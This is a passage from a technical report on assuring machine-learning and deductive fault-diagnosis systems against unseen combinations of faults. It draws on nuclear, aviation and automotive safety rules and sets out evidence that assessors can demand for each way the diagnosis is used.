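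The flood also cut the power to many instruments. The water-level reading that operators got from reactor 1 that evening wrongly showed that water still covered the fuel. Any diagnosis system, learned or deductive, would have had the same trouble, because the event that caused the faults had also removed or corrupted the readings needed to recognise them. Laboratory tests that inject two faults while every sensor works do not cover this situation.

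### What nuclear and aircraft rules require

The single-failure criterion, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies to American reactors, requires a safety system to keep working after any one failure. The NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* count several failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure. Under this definition, a designer has to allow for a leak that disables two components, but not for two components that fail for unrelated reasons.

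The criteria also require the protection system to enter a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or becomes disconnected. Designers must use different kinds of equipment where practical, so that one problem doesn't disable all the backups. However, the introduction to the criteria lists systematic failures that affect several backups at once as one of the matters that still need suitable requirements.

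A classifier's mistakes are systematic. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that methods developed for random hardware failures do not suit software or learned models. If two pumps each fail independently 1% of the time, both are out of action 0.01% of the time. But if a classifier misdiagnoses 1% of fault combinations, a second copy with the same inputs misdiagnoses the same 1%. For common-cause failures, NRC's *CCF Criteria Summary* makes a related distinction between a single malfunction and a digital design defect. A plant's basic design must withstand the malfunction, and analysts use conservative methods for it. The defect lies beyond the events that the basic design must withstand, and analysts may use best estimates.

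A proposed change to American nuclear rules, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (July 2026), would let applicants deviate from the design criteria without a formal exemption. Slides for an August public meeting, NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), give December 2026 as the estimated date of the final rule. Draft guidance accompanying the proposal sorts events that could start an accident by their expected frequency. Events expected at least once in 10,000 years of reactor operation get the traditional conservative analysis. For rarer events, down to once in a million years, analysts may assume that all equipment works unless the starting event disables it. The analysis of these rarer events would therefore leave out an unrelated second fault but still include one that shares a cause with the first.

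The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supports the proposal overall but warns in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) that removing detailed requirements could accidentally create new safety vulnerabilities. Part 53, a separate licensing framework that the NRC announced in March 2026, already relies more on risk assessment. The law firm Perkins Coie describes it as a departure from standard design rules such as single-failure assumptions.

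Aircraft rules deal with combinations of failures more directly. The European and American certification rules for large aeroplanes, both numbered 25.1309, do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. They also require every catastrophic combination to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers commonly follow an industry guideline, ARP4754B, to develop aircraft systems. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds recommendations for applying it.

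A hidden fault can push the risk of a catastrophe above the one-in-a-billion limit. Suppose two components back each other up, each fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and losing both is catastrophic. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But suppose a fault in one of them stays hidden until the next inspection, and inspections are 1,000 hours apart. That component is then faulty about 0.5% of the time, and the chance of losing both rises to about one in 20 million per hour, 50 times the limit. The current rules therefore restrict hidden faults that need only one more failure to cause a catastrophe. A classifier that identifies one fault of a pair and misses the other may leave such a fault in the aircraft.

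### Rules for learned components

Rules for machine learning are newer and mostly unfinished. According to Aviation Today (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a system trained on samples would also work on "unseen operational data". EASA proposed "learning assurance", in which developers provide evidence about the training data and the learning process as well as the finished system.

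In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds automation that may run with no human present, and symbolic AI, which includes systems that reason with explicit rules. Industry is writing a standard, ED-324, for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. SAE International (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

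The most useful principle for diagnosis is that the evidence required should depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA (2026) presented this principle to aviation authorities in a September paper. If an approved organisation fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may need no formal qualification. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without checking it, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA also suggests that authorities ask whether the validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". The paper does not mention fault combinations, so an assessor of a diagnosis system would have to ask about them specifically.

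Developers also have to define the conditions in which a learned system may operate. Torens and Gupta (2025) describe monitoring these conditions in flight, such as altitude, lighting, weather and geographical limits, and checking that they match the training data. A diagnosis system could pass all these checks while two faults occur together for the first time, because the weather and altitude may be ordinary. The definition should therefore also state which faults may be present and in which combinations. Developers may need help with this, since *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA's guidelines depend on such definitions but give no further guidance on writing them.

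For cars, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It covers safety-related systems in production vehicles and concentrates on machine learning. Its scope includes a classifier in the car that checks whether the brakes are healthy, but not a workshop computer that helps a mechanic, although the workshop computer's developers can use the document as a reference. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and in October registered a new project, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, whose first part will define terms and concepts.

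### Five questions for an assessor

These documents do not replace an examination of the particular machine. Five questions cover most of what an assessor needs to know about unseen fault combinations.

| Question | Convincing evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Are the fault effects additive or decoupled, and how do the developers know? | A physical reason, confirmed by recordings of some combinations | Recordings of single faults only |
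| Which combinations did they test? | A list that includes combinations with shared causes and those with the worst consequences | A high average accuracy on mostly single faults |
| What happens when the system rejects a case? | A safe procedure that people have time to carry out | The label "unknown" and no procedure |
| What does a missed second fault cost? | An analysis of what could happen while it stays hidden | An expectation that the next inspection will find it |
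| Can an independent check veto the answer? | A check that uses other sensors or another kind of reasoning | A second classifier trained on the same recordings |

Additivity and decoupling come first because the value of the other evidence depends on them. If a physical argument supports either one, tests on single faults are also evidence about combinations. Without such an argument, a good result on one pair of faults may be no evidence that the classifier will recognise another pair.

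Whether rejection is a safe response depends on the machine. A factory can usually stop a conveyor belt and wait for an expert, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Staff also have to deal with the rejections, and may start to ignore them if four in five are false alarms, as in the earlier example of a detector with 4% errors.

An independent check must be unaffected by the faults as well as separate from the classifier. If the check and the classifier use the same pressure sensor, a fault in that sensor can mislead both. The check must also suit the claim being tested. A bench test can confirm that a part the classifier named is faulty, but it can't detect a second fault elsewhere. Running the whole machine after the repair is a better way to find a second fault, provided the test includes the loads and speeds at which that fault matters.

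### Four uses of the same diagnosis

The same wrong diagnosis can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Suppose the main pump in a cooling system has failed, and the standby pump has a worn bearing. The bearing causes no symptoms while the standby pump is idle, but the pump will seize soon after it starts. The classifier reports only the main pump's failure.

If a technician uses this diagnosis as advice, the harm is small. The technician repairs the main pump, tests the standby pump and finds the second fault. Repairing one fault at a time can turn an unseen combination into a familiar case, because only one fault is left after the first repair. This approach fails if the remaining fault damages the new part, as the hot resistor damaged the new capacitor, or if the technician trusts the classifier so much that nobody runs the final test. EASA warns that people may trust AI too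 much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

If a logical method has already listed the possible diagnoses, the classifier only ranks them, for example by putting "main pump" first and "both pumps" further down. But if the display shows only the top three, or the crew has time to check only one, a low-ranked diagnosis is in effect rejected.

If the classifier's output triggers a safe state in which the system shuts down, the classifier only has to detect a fault, not identify which pump has failed. It can therefore succeed even on a combination it cannot identify. But the safe state must remain safe with both faults present. A reactor, for example, still needs cooling after it shuts down, so shutting it down is not enough if both pumps have failed.

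If the classifier chooses the recovery action, the controller switches to the standby pump, the bearing seizes and the machine overheats while everyone believes the problem has been solved. The switch relied as much on the classifier finding no fault in the standby pump as on it finding one in the main pump. *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems* (Li and Groth, 2026) makes the broader point that even a correct fault label may not justify an intervention, because it may name a symptom instead of the cause.

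| Use | Effect of missing the second fault | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to a technician | Usually a longer repair | Useful accuracy on held-out combinations, and a test of the whole machine after each repair |
| Ranking diagnoses from a logical method | The true diagnosis moves down the list | A sound model behind the list, and a guarantee that a low rank never removes a diagnosis |
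| Triggering a safe state | Often none, if the other fault triggers it | Detection rates for dangerous combinations, including masked ones; the cost of false alarms; a state that stays safe with several faults |
| Choosing a recovery action automatically | The action may fail or cause harm | Evidence that every part the action relies on is healthy, an independent veto and a fallback |

The costs of the two possible mistakes determine when to trigger a safe state. Let p be the probability of a dangerous fault, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a needless shutdown. Shutting down is the cheaper choice on average when

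p > F / (F + M)

If a needless shutdown costs €50,000 and a missed fault costs €5 million, the machine should stop as soon as the probability of a dangerous fault exceeds about 1%. This rule works only if the classifier's probabilities are realistic. The classifier that assigned a probability of 99.995% to a single fault when two were present would assign almost none to a dangerous combination, so the machine would keep running if the single fault was harmless.

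Engineers can reduce this danger by allowing the classifier to start a shutdown but never to prevent one. The existing protection, such as a fixed temperature limit, then still works as before. If the classifier misses a fault combination, the machine is no less safe than it was without the classifier, unless people have relaxed other precautions because they rely on the classifier.

Automatic recovery needs far stronger evidence. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, 6% of faulty cases are combinations, and a wrong action on a combination always causes a catastrophe. To stay below one catastrophe in a billion hours, the classifier can be wrong about no more than one combination in 60,000. By the same statistics that put the error rate below about 1% after 300 error-free trials, a laboratory would need about 180,000 independent trials without an error, which is probably impractical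 because it would have to damage so many machines.

An independent check could make the task manageable. If it stops 999 out of 1,000 wrong actions, the classifier can be wrong about as many as one combination in 60. About 180 error-free trials could establish that rate. The laboratory would also have to test the check on about 3,000 wrong answers, and the check would have to catch them all. Those answers need to resemble the classifier's real mistakes, because a check that catches obvious errors may still accept plausible ones. The check only blocks the wrong action, so the controller also needs a safe alternative.

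### The same questions for a deductive system

A deductive system does not need to assume that fault effects add up, but it needs a correct description of the parts and their connections, which is hard to guarantee. NRC staff found a compiled set of failure modes for digital safety systems useful for design, but concluded that it might not be suitable for determining how safe a system is, because a particular system could have failure modes missing from the set. Li and Groth similarly warn that, in diagrams used for diagnosis, a physical connection between two parts does not guarantee that one affects the other.

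Deductive systems therefore also need to be tested on combinations of faults. In *SYSAI for System Health Management*, He and Schumann describe software for testing diagnosis systems in autonomous aircraft and spacecraft. They regard any such diagnosis system as safety-critical, whether engineers wrote its rules or it learned from data. Since nobody can test every combination of faults and severities, their software runs simulations concentrated on the boundaries where the diagnosis changes. They illustrate it with a NASA test bed for electrical power systems.

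A diagnostic system can miss a fault even when each of its rules looks correct. Suppose a rule reports a fault when two signals are both low. One signal drops below its limit after four seconds, while the other drops after one second and recovers after three. The signals are never low at the same time, so the system never reports the fault. A second fault that slows one of the signals could cause the same error in a rule that worked well in single-fault tests.

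A system that uses a weak fault model hardly ever warns that its model is wrong, because it can almost always find a diagnosis: "everything is faulty" is consistent with almost any readings. In the multiplier circuit with the broken wire, it identified a working multiplier as faulty, with complete certainty. A strong fault model without an "unknown" mode can do better, because readings that contradict every listed mode show that the model is missing something.

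A deductive system can also miss the second fault in the cooling system. The failed main pump explains all the symptoms, so the only minimal diagnosis contains that pump alone. A controller that treats every component outside the minimal diagnosis as healthy will switch to the standby pump, just as it did after the classifier's diagnosis. With either kind of system, the controller should start the standby pump briefly under load before relying on it.

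Engineers can add a missing wire to the deductive system's model without retraining anything, whereas developers who retrain a classifier have to test whether it has become worse at other fault combinations. But until somebody notices that the wire is missing, the deductive system can misdiagnose any combination that involves it.
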